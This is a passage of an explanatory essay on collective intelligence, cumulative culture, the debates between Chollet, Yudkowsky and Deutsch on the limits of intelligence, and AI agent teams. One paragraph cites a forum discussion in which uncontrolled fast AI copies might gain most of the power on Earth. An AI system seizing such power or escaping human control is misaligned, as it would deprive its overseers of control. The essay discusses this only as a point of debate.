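| 1 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 2 | 71% | 77% | 87% |
| 10 | 32% | 53% | 74% |
| 100 | 10% | 46% | 71% |
| Unlimited | 0% | 45% | 71% |

If people's errors have a correlation of 0.2, the average of an infinite crowd's estimates is only as accurate as the average from five people whose errors are independent. People who have read the same books and learned from the same teachers tend to make the same mistakes, so real crowds reach this limit early. This limit is a method ceiling, because a better method than averaging could exceed it.

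The formula also assumes that everyone is equally accurate, and it compares the group with a typical member. Suppose that one expert's typical error is half that of everyone else. She beats the average of ten ordinary people, which has 53 per cent of one ordinary person's error, and loses narrowly to the average of an unlimited crowd. Giving her guess the same weight as much worse ones can also make the group less accurate than she is alone. If her typical error is 1 kilogram, nine colleagues have typical errors of 4 kilograms, and all the errors are independent, then the average has a typical error of 1.2 kilograms, so the group would do better to use only her guess.

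Averaging nevertheless works well when no one in the group is much better than the rest and people make different mistakes. AI Impacts' *Coordinated human action as example of superhuman intelligence*, a survey by a research group that studies the future of AI, cites a 1924 experiment in which people judged the weights of objects. The averages were more accurate than individual judgements, and larger groups did better than smaller ones. Engineers use the same method when they combine AI models that make different mistakes. Averaging also helps teams of human forecasters, and it may help a single model that learns from many people's work.

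### Dividing the work and catching mistakes

A hospital divides work among specialists rather than averaging their opinions. A surgeon, a pharmacist and a radiographer each know things that the others do not, and none would have time in one life to learn all three jobs properly. According to AI Impacts, members of a group can specialise, teach each other what they would otherwise have to discover for themselves, and reject each other's bad ideas. A group can also do more of the same work. Ten therapists can see ten times as many patients as one, though this does not make the therapy any better.

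Catching mistakes may be the most important advantage groups have on hard problems. In 1932 Marjorie Shaw gave logical and spatial puzzles to people working alone and in groups of four. The groups succeeded much more often. The suggestions they rejected were usually wrong, and the person who rejected a suggestion was usually not the one who had made it. People seem to see flaws more easily in someone else's idea than in their own.

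In other early experiments, groups mostly did better than individuals, but their advantage had limits. In a 1938 study, groups were better than individuals at completing crosswords but not at making them. In 1952, researchers found that pairs and groups of four both beat individuals at a game like twenty questions, but the groups of four did no better than the pairs.

These studies mostly compare a group with an individual picked at random, whom a group can easily outperform. If each person has a one in five chance of solving a puzzle, four people working separately have a 59 per cent chance that at least one of them will solve it. A group that only accepted the right answer when a member found it would therefore seem about three times as able as an individual, although its best member had done all the work. To show that a group exceeds its best member, an experiment has to include problems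 that no member could solve alone. Shaw's study included two puzzles that no individual solved, and no group solved them either.

### Do groups have a general intelligence?

People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, a pattern psychologists summarise as a single factor called general intelligence, or *g*. Woolley et al. (2010), in *Evidence for a Collective Intelligence Factor in the Performance of Human Groups*, looked for the same pattern in groups. They gave 40 groups of three people varied tasks, such as solving visual puzzles, brainstorming, and planning a shopping trip. Groups that did well on one task tended to do well on the others. A single factor, which the researchers called *c*, accounted for 43 per cent of the differences in scores, and the next factor for only 18 per cent.

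The groups then played draughts against a computer. Their *c* scores correlated with their results at 0.52, accounting for about 27 per cent of the variation. The members' average intelligence correlated with the results at only 0.18 and the cleverest member's intelligence at 0.13, and neither correlation was statistically significant. A second study, of 152 groups of two to five people, also found a single main factor, but its correlation with the final task, an architectural design problem, was weaker at 0.28. Groups had higher *c* scores if their members took more equal turns at speaking and were better at judging emotions from photographs of eyes.

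*How much have we progressed in understanding the key mysteries of human intelligence?*, a chapter of a 2021 report from AI100, Stanford University's long-running study of AI, concluded from this that a group's performance does not depend on its members' IQs. Later work by the same researchers does not support so strong a conclusion. In *Quantifying collective intelligence in human groups*, Riedl, Kim and colleagues (2021) combined 22 studies of 5,279 people in 1,356 groups. They found strong support for a general factor, which accounted for 44 per cent of the differences on average. How the members worked together predicted this factor best, followed by their individual skill and then the make-up of the group.

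Critics doubt that a general factor of collective intelligence exists, or that it is anything more than the intelligence of the members. In *Smart groups of smart people*, Bates and Gupta (2016) tested 106 groups and traced about 80 per cent of the differences between them to the members' IQs. Marcus Credé and Garett Howardson reanalysed six earlier samples, with 487 groups in total, and concluded that no general factor explained much of the variation across tasks. The original researchers defended their method in *Measuring Collective Intelligence in Groups* (Woolley, Kim and Malone, 2018).

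*g versus c* (Rowe, Hattie and Hester, 2021) is the most useful check on both sides. Across eight samples with 857 groups, *c* had an average correlation of 0.26 with performance on a separate task, half the figure from the first study. In the five samples that also measured members' IQs, with 366 groups, average IQ had a correlation of 0.06 with performance. These figures are weak evidence that *c* is the better predictor, because about 80 per cent of the studies were too small to detect such effects reliably, and larger bodies of earlier research on teams found a correlation of 0.28 between members' average intelligence and performance. More worryingly, the original researchers and their associates reproduced the factor every time they tried, while every attempt by independent researchers failed partly or completely.

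Riedl and colleagues' larger analysis does not settle this, because it included only studies that used the team's own tests. Independent work has continued to find more than one factor. *High-performing teams* (Rowe, Hattie and Munro, 2024) tested 85 students in 29 groups and found two, one for knowledge and one for reasoning. Some of the original researchers have also moved beyond a single general factor. *The Structure of Collective Intelligence* (Kommol, Riedl and Woolley, 2025) analysed data from the same number of people and groups as the 2021 study, and found strong support for separate abilities in memory, attention and reasoning beneath the general one.

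The dispute matters for choosing a team, but it has little bearing on whether intelligence has a ceiling near the human level. A factor like *c* describes how groups differ from one another. Whether or not it exists, every group could do worse than its best member, or far better. All of these experiments used groups of two to six people who worked together for a few hours, much smaller and shorter-lived than a company or a scientific field.

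### Are firms and sciences already superhuman?

Modern passenger aircraft, processor chips and national power grids each contain the work of so many specialists that no single person understands all of it. If "superhuman" means better than the best individual at a stated task, the organisations that produce these things are superhuman. They would come close to Bostrom's idea of a collective superintelligence, except that he requires one to far exceed every existing collective.

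A commenter on AI Impacts' survey suggested going further and comparing AI with a large scientific institute, a national state, or the whole of science over the last hundred years. A century of science has an advantage over an institute because each generation of scientists starts with what earlier ones discovered.

In a reply among the comments on the same survey, Eliezer Yudkowsky objects to calling corporations superintelligent. His objection depends on an idea he calls instrumental efficiency. An agent is efficient relative to you if you cannot find a better way to reach its goals than the one it has chosen. A strong chess program is efficient relative to a grandmaster, so when the program makes a move that looks like a mistake, the grandmaster should assume that he has missed something.

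Yudkowsky argues that corporations are not superintelligences, because outsiders can see their errors. A corporation's share price often jumps when it dismisses its chief executive or abandons a project, which shows that many investors had already recognised the mistake. The mistake could last for years because those investors had no way to profit from correcting it. Yudkowsky adds that if corporations were efficient, you could get the best nuclear power station that humans can imagine by writing a good enough contract with a corporation.

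AI Impacts agreed that existing corporations are probably far below the upper limit of what a superintelligence could do, but argued that efficiency is relative. A corporation may be less efficient than a financial market, which combines the judgement of far more people, but still more efficient than any one person.

AI Impacts is right that the test depends on who is looking, and the board games support this. KataGo is far stronger than any Go professional on average, yet it can be caught in a trap that a beginner can learn to avoid. An occasional obvious mistake therefore does not prove that a system is below the human level. Spotting one error in a large company from outside is also easier than running the company without making others. If thousands of people criticise its decisions, some will be right by chance.

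Yudkowsky's objection is stronger against the claim that corporations are examples of what a superintelligent mind would be like. Organisations outperform individuals mainly on work that people can divide up. An aircraft has hundreds of thousands of parts, and different teams can work on the wings and the engines. A chess position is harder to divide because the best move depends on the whole board, so a company without computers could not beat Carlsen just by hiring more people. Each part of an aircraft's design is also something that some engineer can understand. Groups therefore give good evidence that a single person's output is far below what is possible, but much weaker evidence that a mind could have ideas no human could follow.

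### Teams made of copies

A company of AI systems would avoid some of the weaknesses of a human one. Training a new employee takes months, and a retiring expert takes most of her knowledge with her. The AI company could train one specialist and then run thousands of copies, each with the same memories. Genewein and colleagues point out that identical systems could also share what they learn directly. Each copy would calculate how its parameters should change based on its own experience, and all the copies would then adopt the average of those changes. People lose much of their experience when they put it into words to share it.

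Genewein and colleagues note that a record of someone else's decisions may not be enough to teach you to make good ones, because it does not show what would have happened if you had acted differently.

Copies would also make a poor crowd. They share training and blind spots, so their errors should be much more correlated than those of different people. If the correlation is 0.8, then by the averaging formula ten copies reduce the typical error only to 91 per cent of a single copy's, and an unlimited number only to 89 per cent. A copy that checks another's work may miss a mistake for the same reason the other made it. Anyone who wanted the benefits of a crowd would have to use different models, or give the copies different information and training.

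Speed solves a different problem from numbers. In 1967 the computer designer Gene Amdahl pointed out that extra processors shorten only the part of a job that can be divided among them. If a fraction $f$ of the work has to happen in sequence, then $n$ workers need

$$f + \frac{1-f}{n}$$

of the time one worker would take. This has the same form as the averaging formula. If a fifth of the work is sequential, ten workers finish in 28 per cent of the time, and no number of workers can finish in less than 20 per cent. Ten copies that each run ten times as fast would need only 2.8 per cent, because speed shortens the sequential part as well.

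People disagree about whether enough fast copies of a genius-level AI would amount to a different kind of intelligence. *How Smart Are Humans?*, a forum essay, suggests that AI might end up as a population of geniuses, none of them incomprehensibly intelligent. A commenter replied that a genius running 10,000 times as fast on 10,000 processors would amount to a god. The essay's author agreed that such a population would probably end up with most of the power on Earth if nobody controlled it, but thought that the difference still mattered. For example, people could prevent the copies from communicating freely and still get useful work from each one, but they couldn't divide a single superintelligent mind in that way.

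### When teams of AI agents beat one agent

Since 2025, researchers have been able to compare teams with individuals using AI agents, which are programs that use a language model and tools such as web search to carry out tasks in many steps. In *How we built our multi-agent research system* (June 2025), Anthropic described a team in which a lead agent divided a question among several other agents that searched at the same time. On the company's own test of research questions, the team scored 90 per cent higher than a single agent using the same model as the lead agent. The team did best on questions that were easy to split, such as who sits on the boards of all the information technology companies in a large stock index.

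The team also read and wrote nearly four times as much text in total as a single agent. On a separate test of web browsing, Anthropic found that the amount of text explained 80 per cent of the differences in performance. Much of the team's advantage may therefore have come from doing more work rather than from collaboration.

Yubin Kim and colleagues tried to separate these effects in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (December 2025). They compared single agents with four kinds of team in 180 combinations of model, team and task, and kept the computing budgets equal. The results depended heavily on the task:

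- In financial analysis, a team with a coordinator scored about 81 per cent higher than a single agent. Different agents could look at revenue, costs and competitors at the same time.
- In web browsing, the best kind of team gained about 9 per cent.
- In a planning task set in the game Minecraft, where each step depends on the one before, every kind of team did worse than a single agent, by between 39 and 70 per cent.

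Messages between agents used up part of a fixed budget that a single agent could use on the problem. Teams also tended to stop helping once a single agent could solve about 45 per cent of the tasks, because there was less room to improve and the overhead of coordination remained. Agents that worked separately and unchecked multiplied errors about 17 times, compared with about four times when a coordinator reviewed their work.

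Two experiments from early 2026 found that AI agents working together could do worse than a single agent. In *CooperBench* (January 2026), Arpandeep Khatua and colleagues gave pairs of agents two related changes to make to the same software. The pairs succeeded about 30 per cent less often than one agent that made both changes. In *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back* (February 2026), Aneesh Pappu and colleagues put one agent with expert knowledge into a team with others. The teams did worse than their expert, by up to 38 per cent, even when the researchers told them who the expert was. They tended to compromise between the expert's view and those of less knowledgeable members, which made their answers worse.

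These experiments used models that newer ones have since surpassed, and most of the teams had only a few members and simple rules for working together. A better method of organising the agents could change the result, as Krush's analysis tree did for the World Team. But the experiments do show that copying an AI many times does not automatically produce a more intelligent group. The gain depends on whether the work can be divided and whether the team can tell a good answer from a bad one, as it does in human teams.

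### DeepMind's yardstick for superintelligence

"Smarter than any human" is an ambiguous standard because a group can outperform an individual. A system could beat every person at a task and still do worse than a good laboratory. Genewein and colleagues therefore compare the system with tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts working for ten years, a group roughly the size of a research field or a large corporation. To meet their standard, the system would also have to finish in a tenth of the time or less, and do so reliably on virtually every kind of task that people care about.

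If the best way for people to do a task is to leave it to one person, that person's performance is the standard. In chess, the human side would be Carlsen or the best-organised team anyone could recruit, whichever was stronger. Chess programs would pass that part of the test but fail the test as a whole, because they can only play chess.

Twenty thousand experts working for ten years do 200,000 person-years of work. An AI company could supply that much thinking in one year by running 200,000 copies of a single expert at human speed. Whether the copies would pass depends on the same things that make human groups succeed. They would have to divide the problem sensibly, catch each other's mistakes, and find a way to make up for their lack of variety.

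The standard is higher than what any real organisation achieves, because the imaginary experts coordinate well. They would not lose a vote through a failed email or keep a bad chief executive for years. Nobody can run the comparison, so a judgement that a system has passed would rest on estimates of what the experts would have achieved.

Genewein and colleagues considered a simpler definition, under which a system is superintelligent if adding a large group of people to it makes no difference to what it can do. They rejected it, partly because it might be much harder to meet. People working with a powerful AI may still improve on its results long after it has surpassed anything they could do without it.

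If the experts were not limited to the technology of 2010, they would keep improving, since the same people can do more with better tools and education. In the extreme case, they could match a superintelligence at any task by first building one of their own.

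## The growth of human capability with the same brains

What people can do has grown enormously over history, while their brains have changed little. People who lived 300,000 years ago already had brains about as large as ours. *The Evolution of Modern Human Brain Shape* (Simon Neubauer, Jean-Jacques Hublin and Philipp Gunz, 2018) found that the brain reached its present shape between about 100,000 and 35,000 years ago. Evolution has continued since then. In 2024, Ali Akbari, David Reich and colleagues used ancient DNA from western Eurasia and reported that selection had favoured some gene variants linked to higher intelligence test scores today. But selection is slow, and most of the growth in what people can do happened within about ten generations.

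| Measure | Early figure | Recent figure | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| World population | 4 million (10,000 BC) | over 8 billion | about 2,000 times |
| Output per person per year | about $1,100 (1820) | about $16,700 (2022) | about 15 times |
| Energy use per person | about 100 watts, as food | over 2,000 watts | over 20 times |

The early population figure comes from the economist Michael Kremer. The output figures are in 2011 dollars and come from the Maddison Project, which reconstructs historical incomes. Foragers burned wood as well as eating food, so energy use grew less than the table shows.

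None of these series measures thinking. Chess comes closer, because the rules have hardly changed for 500 years and the players sit at the board without tools. A modern engine can calculate how much worse each move in an old game was than the engine's own choice. In *Life Cycle Patterns of Cognitive Performance over the Long Run* (2020), Anthony Strittmatter, Uwe Sunde and Dainis Zegners did this for more than 24,000 games that world champions and their opponents played between 1890 and 2014. Later generations played closer to the engine's choices.

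The ranking of individual champions depends on the method. Matej Guid and Ivan Bratko (2006) found that José Raúl Capablanca, champion in the 1920s, made the smallest average errors, but he preferred simple positions, where accuracy is easier. Jean-Marc Alliot (2017) used a much stronger engine and put Carlsen first and Wilhelm Steinitz, the first official champion, last. Carlsen has a century of other people's games to learn from, programs to train with, and far more rivals than Steinitz had, so his better play can be explained without supposing that he has a different kind of brain. Even so, the whole improvement since 1890 is small compared with engines' current lead over Carlsen.

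### What stranded explorers lacked

The anthropologist Joseph Henrich attributes most human success to cumulative culture, the knowledge and tools that each generation inherits and adds to. In *The Secret of Our Success* (2015), he examines how people manage without the right inherited knowledge and tools by looking at explorers stranded in places where others lived well.

In 1861 Robert Burke and William Wills ran out of food in the Australian interior. The local Yandruwandha people made flour from nardoo, a fern containing an enzyme that destroys vitamin B1. Their way of washing and heating it made it safe, but the explorers copied only part of the preparation. Burke and Wills ate large amounts of it and wasted away. Their companion John King survived because the Yandruwandha took him in. In 1848, 105 men of Sir John Franklin's expedition abandoned their ships near King William Island in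 the Arctic, and all of them died in a region where Inuit families had lived for centuries.

The Yandruwandha could improve their recipe in small steps over many generations without knowing about vitamins. Burke and Wills had only a few months and were hungry and ill, so their deaths show that ordinary intelligence cannot quickly replace an inherited technique, but not how much better a far more capable mind would have done.

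### Why the number of people matters

Henrich also proposed, in a 2004 paper, that a small population may be unable to keep a difficult skill. Suppose that everyone in a population of $N$ tries to copy its most skilled member. Most copies are worse than the original, but a few people, by luck or insight, do better. The average skill, $\bar{z}$, then changes in each generation by

$$\Delta \bar{z} = -a + b\,(0.577 + \ln N)$$

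where $a$ is how much a typical learner loses in copying and $b$ is how much learners vary. More learners means more chances that someone surpasses the teacher. If $a$ is eight times $b$, average skill rises only when there are more than about 1,700 people. For a harder skill, with $a$ nine times $b$, the threshold is about 4,500. A society can therefore reach a ceiling that comes from its size and has nothing to do with its members' brains.

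Michelle Kline and Robert Boyd tested the idea in *Population Size Predicts Technological Complexity in Oceania* (2010) by counting the types of fishing gear in ten island societies. Larger populations tended to have more types. Malekula, with 1,100 people, had 13, and Hawaii, with 275,000, had 71. Hawaii therefore had 250 times as many people as Malekula but only five or six times as many types of gear. Mark Collard and colleagues studied hunter-gatherers elsewhere and found that population size predicted little, and that people had more elaborate tools where finding food was riskier.

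Henrich's example was Tasmania. Rising seas cut the island off from Australia more than 10,000 years ago, and about 4,000 people lived there when Europeans arrived. They had around two dozen kinds of tool, whereas people on the mainland had hundreds. Archaeologists have found that earlier Tasmanians made bone tools and ate fish but later stopped doing both. Henrich concluded that the population had become too small to maintain its more difficult skills.

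Other researchers dispute nearly every step of this. Dwight Read argued that simple tools were adequate for the food the island offered. Giving up fish could have been sensible if seals and land animals provided more food for the same effort. Krist Vaesen and colleagues (2016) also objected that the model assumes people can find and copy the single best performer, which may rarely happen. The Tasmanian record fits Henrich's model but gives little reason to prefer it to the alternatives. The stranded explorers are better evidence that people depend on inherited knowledge, whatever determines how fast it accumulates.

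### More ideas, at a higher price

Kremer made population the engine of all long-run growth in *Population Growth and Technological Change* (1993). In his model each person has the same small chance of inventing something that everyone can use, so a population twice as large produces ideas twice as fast. For most of history, better technology fed more people instead of making each person richer. Population therefore grew at a rate proportional to its own size:

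$$\frac{\dot{p}}{p} = k p$$

Here $p$ is the population, $\dot{p}$ is its increase per year and $k$ is a constant. Such a population grows faster than exponentially, because each doubling takes half as long as the one before. Ord notes that Kremer found growth rates roughly proportional to population over the last million years. In Kremer's figures, the population was 4 million around 10,000 BC and growing by 0.0045 per cent a year. Around 1960 it was 3 billion and growing by about 2 per cent a year. The population had become 750 times as large and its growth rate about 450 times as high.

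Since the 1960s the population growth rate has fallen by more than half, because people in richer societies have fewer children. The growth described by Kremer's equation could not have continued, since it would have led to an infinite population within decades.

New ideas also take more research effort than they used to. Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb measured this in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020). They defined research productivity as the growth rate of a technology, or of the economy's productivity, divided by the number of researchers working on it, adjusted for their cost. Doubling chip density every two years took 18 times as many researchers in the 2010s as in the early 1970s. For the whole United States economy, research effort had risen 23-fold since the 1930s while research productivity had fallen 41-fold, so growth had slowed to a little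 over half its former rate.

Jones had put the idea into an equation in 1995, which Ord gives as

$$\dot{A} = \delta L^{\lambda} A^{1-\beta}$$

- $A$ is the level of technology, and $\dot{A}$ is how much it improves per year.
- $L$ is the number of researchers and $\delta$ their productivity.
- $\lambda$, which is at most 1, allows for researchers duplicating each other's work.
- $\beta$ measures how much harder new ideas become to find as technology improves.

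Bloom and colleagues estimated $\beta$ at about 3 for the American economy. If $\lambda$ is 1, every doubling of technology then requires eight times as many researchers to keep the same growth rate. Even with a fixed number of researchers, progress would never stop in this model. Technology would rise roughly with the cube root of time, so it would double each time the total time spent on research grew eightfold. Falling research productivity is therefore evidence that progress is getting harder, which is compatible with technology improving a great deal further.

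If AI systems did the research, each improvement in them would also add to the supply of researchers. Ord shows that the model then predicts ever-accelerating growth with a fixed stock of computers if $\lambda$ is greater than $\beta$. Naam (2026), in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, estimates from current data that this feedback would have to be five to ten times stronger just to sustain itself. He still expects very rapid progress, and says better data could change his estimate.

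### Chollet's case for the environment

One reading of this history is that human capability has no ceiling near its present level. In every century, people's greatest achievements looked like the limit of what was possible, and their descendants went far beyond them. But the growth came from inherited knowledge, larger populations and better tools, so one could equally conclude that a cleverer individual mind would add little.

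François Chollet, the AI researcher who created Keras, took the second view in a 2017 essay, *The Implausibility of Intelligence Explosion*. He argued that intelligence always belongs to a larger system of body, surroundings and culture. A gifted person 10,000 years ago would have learned one language of fewer than 5,000 words, never read anything, and met few intellectual challenges. Children who grow up without human company don't develop human intelligence. Chollet concluded that "our environment, not our brain, is acting as the bottleneck to our intelligence." He noted that people with exceptionally high IQs generally don't solve the great unsolved problems or gain exceptional power, as they would if brains were the bottleneck. He thought civilisation might one day build an AI more intelligent than a person, but that this AI couldn't build a more intelligent one alone, just as a person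 can't.

Yudkowsky replied in December 2017 on the website of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which he co-founded. He mainly asked why Chollet's arguments would not also prove that humans can't be much more capable than chimpanzees. Chimpanzees, like humans, depend on their bodies, surroundings and groups. Even the cleverest chimpanzees don't build rockets, but that was no basis for inferring that no primate would reach the Moon. Einstein and von Neumann are likewise weak evidence about the limits of minds, because neither had a brain 100 times larger or 10,000 times faster than usual.

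Yudkowsky used Go to make the same point about culture. AlphaGo Zero worked out the game's theory alone in three days, well enough to beat the masters. No human, however gifted, could do that, so Go skill had seemed to be something only a civilisation could accumulate. He saw no sharp boundary between learning Go and learning to reason or do science that would stop a machine from repeating this. But there may be one, because AlphaGo Zero could practise in an exact simulation of Go, which scientists don't have for the world they study.

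Chollet and Yudkowsky also disagreed about how fast civilisation improves. Chollet wrote that its progress in solving problems had been "measurably linear", and that physics advanced about as much between 1950 and 2000 as in the half-century before. Yudkowsky answered that a graph of world output refutes this. World output is more than 100 times as large as in 1820, so on that measure he is plainly right. He broadly agreed with Chollet about science in recent decades, but blamed human bureaucracies. Bloom and colleagues found that steady progress has needed rapidly growing research effort. This supports Chollet's observation more than his conclusion, because it makes extra researchers, or faster ones, more important.

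How much a better mind could do without the rest of civilisation is a separate question. News India Times' *The AI Folks Don't Seem to Understand Intelligence* cites a calculation by the historian Alex Wellerstein that Los Alamos, where the physicists worked, accounted for 4 per cent of the cost of the Manhattan Project. The factories that produced uranium and plutonium accounted for 80 per cent. Robert Oppenheimer told Congress that scientists alone could not have made the bomb, but that there would have been no bomb without them. A shortage of either intelligence or industry would have stopped the project.

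### What the chimpanzee comparison shows

Yudkowsky's comparison counts strongly against any argument that a mind can't rise much above its present level because it depends on an environment. It is weaker evidence that raw intelligence makes the difference, because humans without culture are much less capable. In 2007 Esther Herrmann and colleagues gave the same tests to chimpanzees and to children aged two and a half. The children did about as well as the chimpanzees on problems involving space, quantities and causes, and much better on learning from other people. Henrich takes this as a sign that our main advantage is the ability to acquire culture.

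But that ability comes from the brain too. Even chimpanzees raised in human homes don't learn to read or do arithmetic as children do. A change in brains made cumulative culture possible, and culture then produced most of the visible growth in capability. So a difference between minds can matter enormously if it lets one of them use an environment that the other can't.

The Conversation's *Why comparisons between AI and human intelligence miss the point* gives the collective nature of human thought as a reason to doubt that AI will surpass it. Burke and Wills would have had a better chance of surviving if they could have read everything written about nardoo. A language model starts with that kind of written knowledge, though it lacks whatever people never wrote down. Developers can also copy a model without loss, so $a$ in Henrich's formula is zero and preserving a skill requires no minimum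 population.

In March 2026 Chollet restated his view in posts quoted in Noah Smith's Noahpinion article *What will more intelligence actually do for us?*. Chollet defined intelligence as how efficiently a mind turns experience into general understanding, and argued that it has an optimum, just as a ball can only get so round. He wrote that smart people are not quite at the optimum, but that further improvement would be marginal. Machines will also have more speed and memory, he said, but people can mostly get those from external tools.

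AIXI shows that an optimum can exist in theory, but nobody has measured how close people are to it. The comparison with a ball works only if people are already near that optimum, since more polishing gains little only when the ball is already nearly round.

### The universality claim

Chimpanzees cannot develop cumulative culture, however much time they have. There may be another threshold above us, beyond which minds could think thoughts that we never could. The physicist David Deutsch, a founder of quantum computing, argues that there is no such threshold.

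Deutsch (2019) argues in *Beyond Reward and Punishment* that all thinking is computation, and that any computer with a universal set of basic operations can imitate any other. He concludes that "human brains can think anything that AGIs can", apart from limits of speed and memory, which technology can equalise. (An AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is a machine that can think in the full human sense.) Deutsch also follows the philosopher Karl Popper in holding that every thinker creates knowledge in the same way, by guessing explanations and criticising them. A machine would need this method too, so it would have no deeper way of thinking.

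The astronomer Martin Rees suggested that parts of reality may be beyond our brains, just as quantum theory is beyond a chimpanzee. In a passage from *The Beginning of Infinity* quoted in the forum post *David Deutsch on Universal Explainers and AI*, Deutsch answers that this "cannot be so". He argues that if the missing capacity is speed or memory, computers can supply it, much as pencil and paper have for centuries.

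Deutsch's account of history fits this. Our ancestors could already think well enough to learn complicated skills from each other, yet they invented almost nothing for hundreds of thousands of years. He blames their cultures, which he believes trained children so thoroughly to conform that hardly anyone could conceive of improvement. He infers this oppression largely from the lack of progress, and there is little direct evidence of it. He accepts that larger populations speed up progress, but points to ancient Athens as evidence that population has never been the main factor. Kremer's model explains the slow start without assuming oppression or less capable brains, because a few million people have few ideas.

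The computer scientist Scott Aaronson reached a similar conclusion in *The Singularity Is Far* (2008), doubting that future AIs would be as incomprehensible to us as we are to dogs. A Turing machine, which has unlimited memory, can check whether the brackets match in an arbitrarily long formula, while a finite automaton, which has a fixed memory, cannot. But above a certain threshold every machine can simulate every other, only faster or slower, so machines do not keep surpassing each other in this way forever. A person who thought 10,000 times as fast as the rest of us would be impressive, but we could still understand the resulting history by replaying it in "extreme slow motion".

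In *More AI debate between me and Steven Pinker!* (2022), Aaronson noted that brains have biological limits and that evolution never optimised them for abstract mathematics. He saw no reason in physics or logic why a machine could not exceed von Neumann's insight by as much as von Neumann's exceeded an average person's.

### Is universal hardware enough?

A computer doesn't need to be powerful to be universal. Cheap home computers of the 1980s had a universal set of operations, and with enough external storage one could run today's best AI models, extremely slowly. Universality in this sense doesn't separate us from apes either. In *David Deutsch*, a 2022 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, Deutsch guessed that intricate changes to an ape's neurons could install a fully human mind in it. If so, the difference between people and apes must be mainly in the software, and the theorem about computers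 does not show that human software can reach every explanation.

Patel objected that people differ in ability. More than a fifth of American adults scored at the lowest level of a national literacy survey, where people struggle to add up a bank deposit slip. If everyone is a universal explainer, any of them should be able to learn quantum computing. Deutsch said that they could, apart from cases of brain damage, if their culture and interests had prepared them for it. He compared this to people who never wanted to learn a language but do so when they have to emigrate. Patel replied that identical twins brought up in different families have very similar IQs, which suggests that people differ in hardware. Deutsch suggested that adults might treat both twins alike because of some trait nobody has identified. That is possible, but a theory is hard to test if it can appeal to unknown factors whenever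 the evidence seems to go against it.

A commenter in the LessWrong discussion *Why do people think humans are stupid* asked at what IQ people become universal, and why someone ten points lower would not be. Deutsch would answer that nearly everyone already is. In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026) instead question whether humans are general at all.

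Carrying out a computation is also different from understanding it. A patient person could work through a chess engine's program by hand and play its moves without knowing why any of them was good. The person would be acting as slow hardware for another mind or program.

### A year of checking for one second of search

Suppose an engine examines 30 million chess positions a second, and a person checks one a second without sleeping. The person would need 30 million seconds, or 347 days, to match one second of the engine's search. At eight hours a day, it would take nearly three years. If the engine searches for three minutes on each of 40 moves, the person would need about 6,800 years of nonstop checking to match its search for the whole game.

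Both can carry out the same computation, as Deutsch and Aaronson say, but only one is fast enough to play in a tournament. Deutsch accepts this kind of limit, and told Patel that some route-planning problems would take longer than the age of the universe to solve. The practical gap also grows as machines improve. Genewein and colleagues estimate that the computing power available for AI, including the effect of better algorithms, grows about tenfold a year. At that rate, if one second of machine work matches a year of human effort now, it would match ten years of human effort a year from now.

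Deutsch's remedy is to give people the same technology. A person with a chess engine can find the engine's moves, but the engine does the searching. Equalising thinking speed would require connecting the hardware to the brain so closely that the person's own thoughts ran faster, which nobody can do yet. Using the machine only as a tool raises the separate question of whom to compare the machine with.

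Towell, in *Intelligence is a Shape, Not a Scalar*, replied to Chollet that a notebook stores facts but doesn't increase the number a person can consider at once, which Towell puts at about seven. Someone looking for patterns among 500 variables, seven at a time, would see 21 pairs per look, so they would need at least 5,941 looks to cover every pair and at least 590,000 to cover every group of three. They would never see a pattern that appears only when ten variables are considered together. They could still calculate it on paper, but they would be following a procedure instead of seeing how the parts fit.

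Towell's example is AlphaFold, a program that predicts protein structures from the interactions of very many parts, which people had failed to do reliably for decades. People designed AlphaFold, which supports Deutsch, but they can't follow its calculation for a given protein in their heads. A reader of *David Deutsch on Universal Explainers and AI* made the general point that only a machine with infinite memory is truly universal, and that a limit on how much a finite mind can hold is also a limit on which theories it can entertain.

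The search that proved checkers is a draw covered roughly 10¹⁴ positions. Reading them at one a second would take over three million years, so no one will ever hold the whole proof in mind. People still understand why it works, because they know how the program searched and can check any part of it.

Even if machines can be far faster than people and have far more memory, the universality claim implies that a person with enough time, paper and teaching could follow any explanation a machine could produce, and that the machine's reasoning could always be divided into steps small enough for a person to check. There might be far too many steps for anyone to check, however. The claim also allows for a machine that makes a thousand years of discoveries in an afternoon, or one that outperforms every person at every task with a deadline.

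## How wide the human range is, and how fast machines cross it

People with nearly identical brains differ enormously in what they can do. Eliezer Yudkowsky thinks these differences look so large only because people mostly compare themselves with each other. His essay *My Childhood Role Model* draws two scales of intelligence. The everyday scale runs from the "village idiot" to Einstein. The other scale places a mouse, a chimpanzee, the village idiot and Einstein near the left-hand end, with the last two very close together, and continues a long way to the right.

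Yudkowsky puts the two men close together because their brains have the same design. Both have a prefrontal cortex, a hippocampus and a cerebellum, and Einstein had at most a few minor genetic advantages. A chimpanzee's brain differs much more from both. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter saw the diagram at a conference in 2006 and thought Einstein should be far to the right, where Yudkowsky would put a computer the size of Jupiter. Yudkowsky concedes that his ideas about that end of the scale come from science fiction, which is not evidence. His better argument is that brains evolved for hunting deer and arguing over the meat, and even with trillions of synapses they struggle to multiply two three-digit numbers.

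If the human range is as narrow as Yudkowsky draws it, machines should cross it quickly. Matthew Barnett writes in *Two explanations for variation in human abilities* that on this view, computers would probably "swoosh right past human level" once they matched the village idiot. In *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse*, the blogger Scott Alexander gives an extreme version, in which an AI that took ten years to get from mouse to chimpanzee and another ten to reach an average person might overtake Einstein the next day.

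### Decades between beginner and champion

Katja Grace and her colleagues at AI Impacts checked this prediction against the history of AI. *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (AI Impacts, 2020) measures from 1957, when the first complete chess program played at roughly a beginner's level, to 2006, when a program's rating passed the highest any person had held. *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (Grace, 2020) found that Go programs were better than beginners by 1987 but did not beat the top-ranked player until 2017. The table adds draughts, from *Time for AI to cross the human range in English draughts* (AI Impacts, 2020), and the video game StarCraft, from *Time for AI to cross the human range in StarCraft* (Korzekwa, 2020). The last row comes from *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (AI Impacts, 2020).

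| Task | Beginner's level | Top human level | Years between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 1957 | 2006 | 49 |
| Draughts | about 1956 | 1994 | about 38 |
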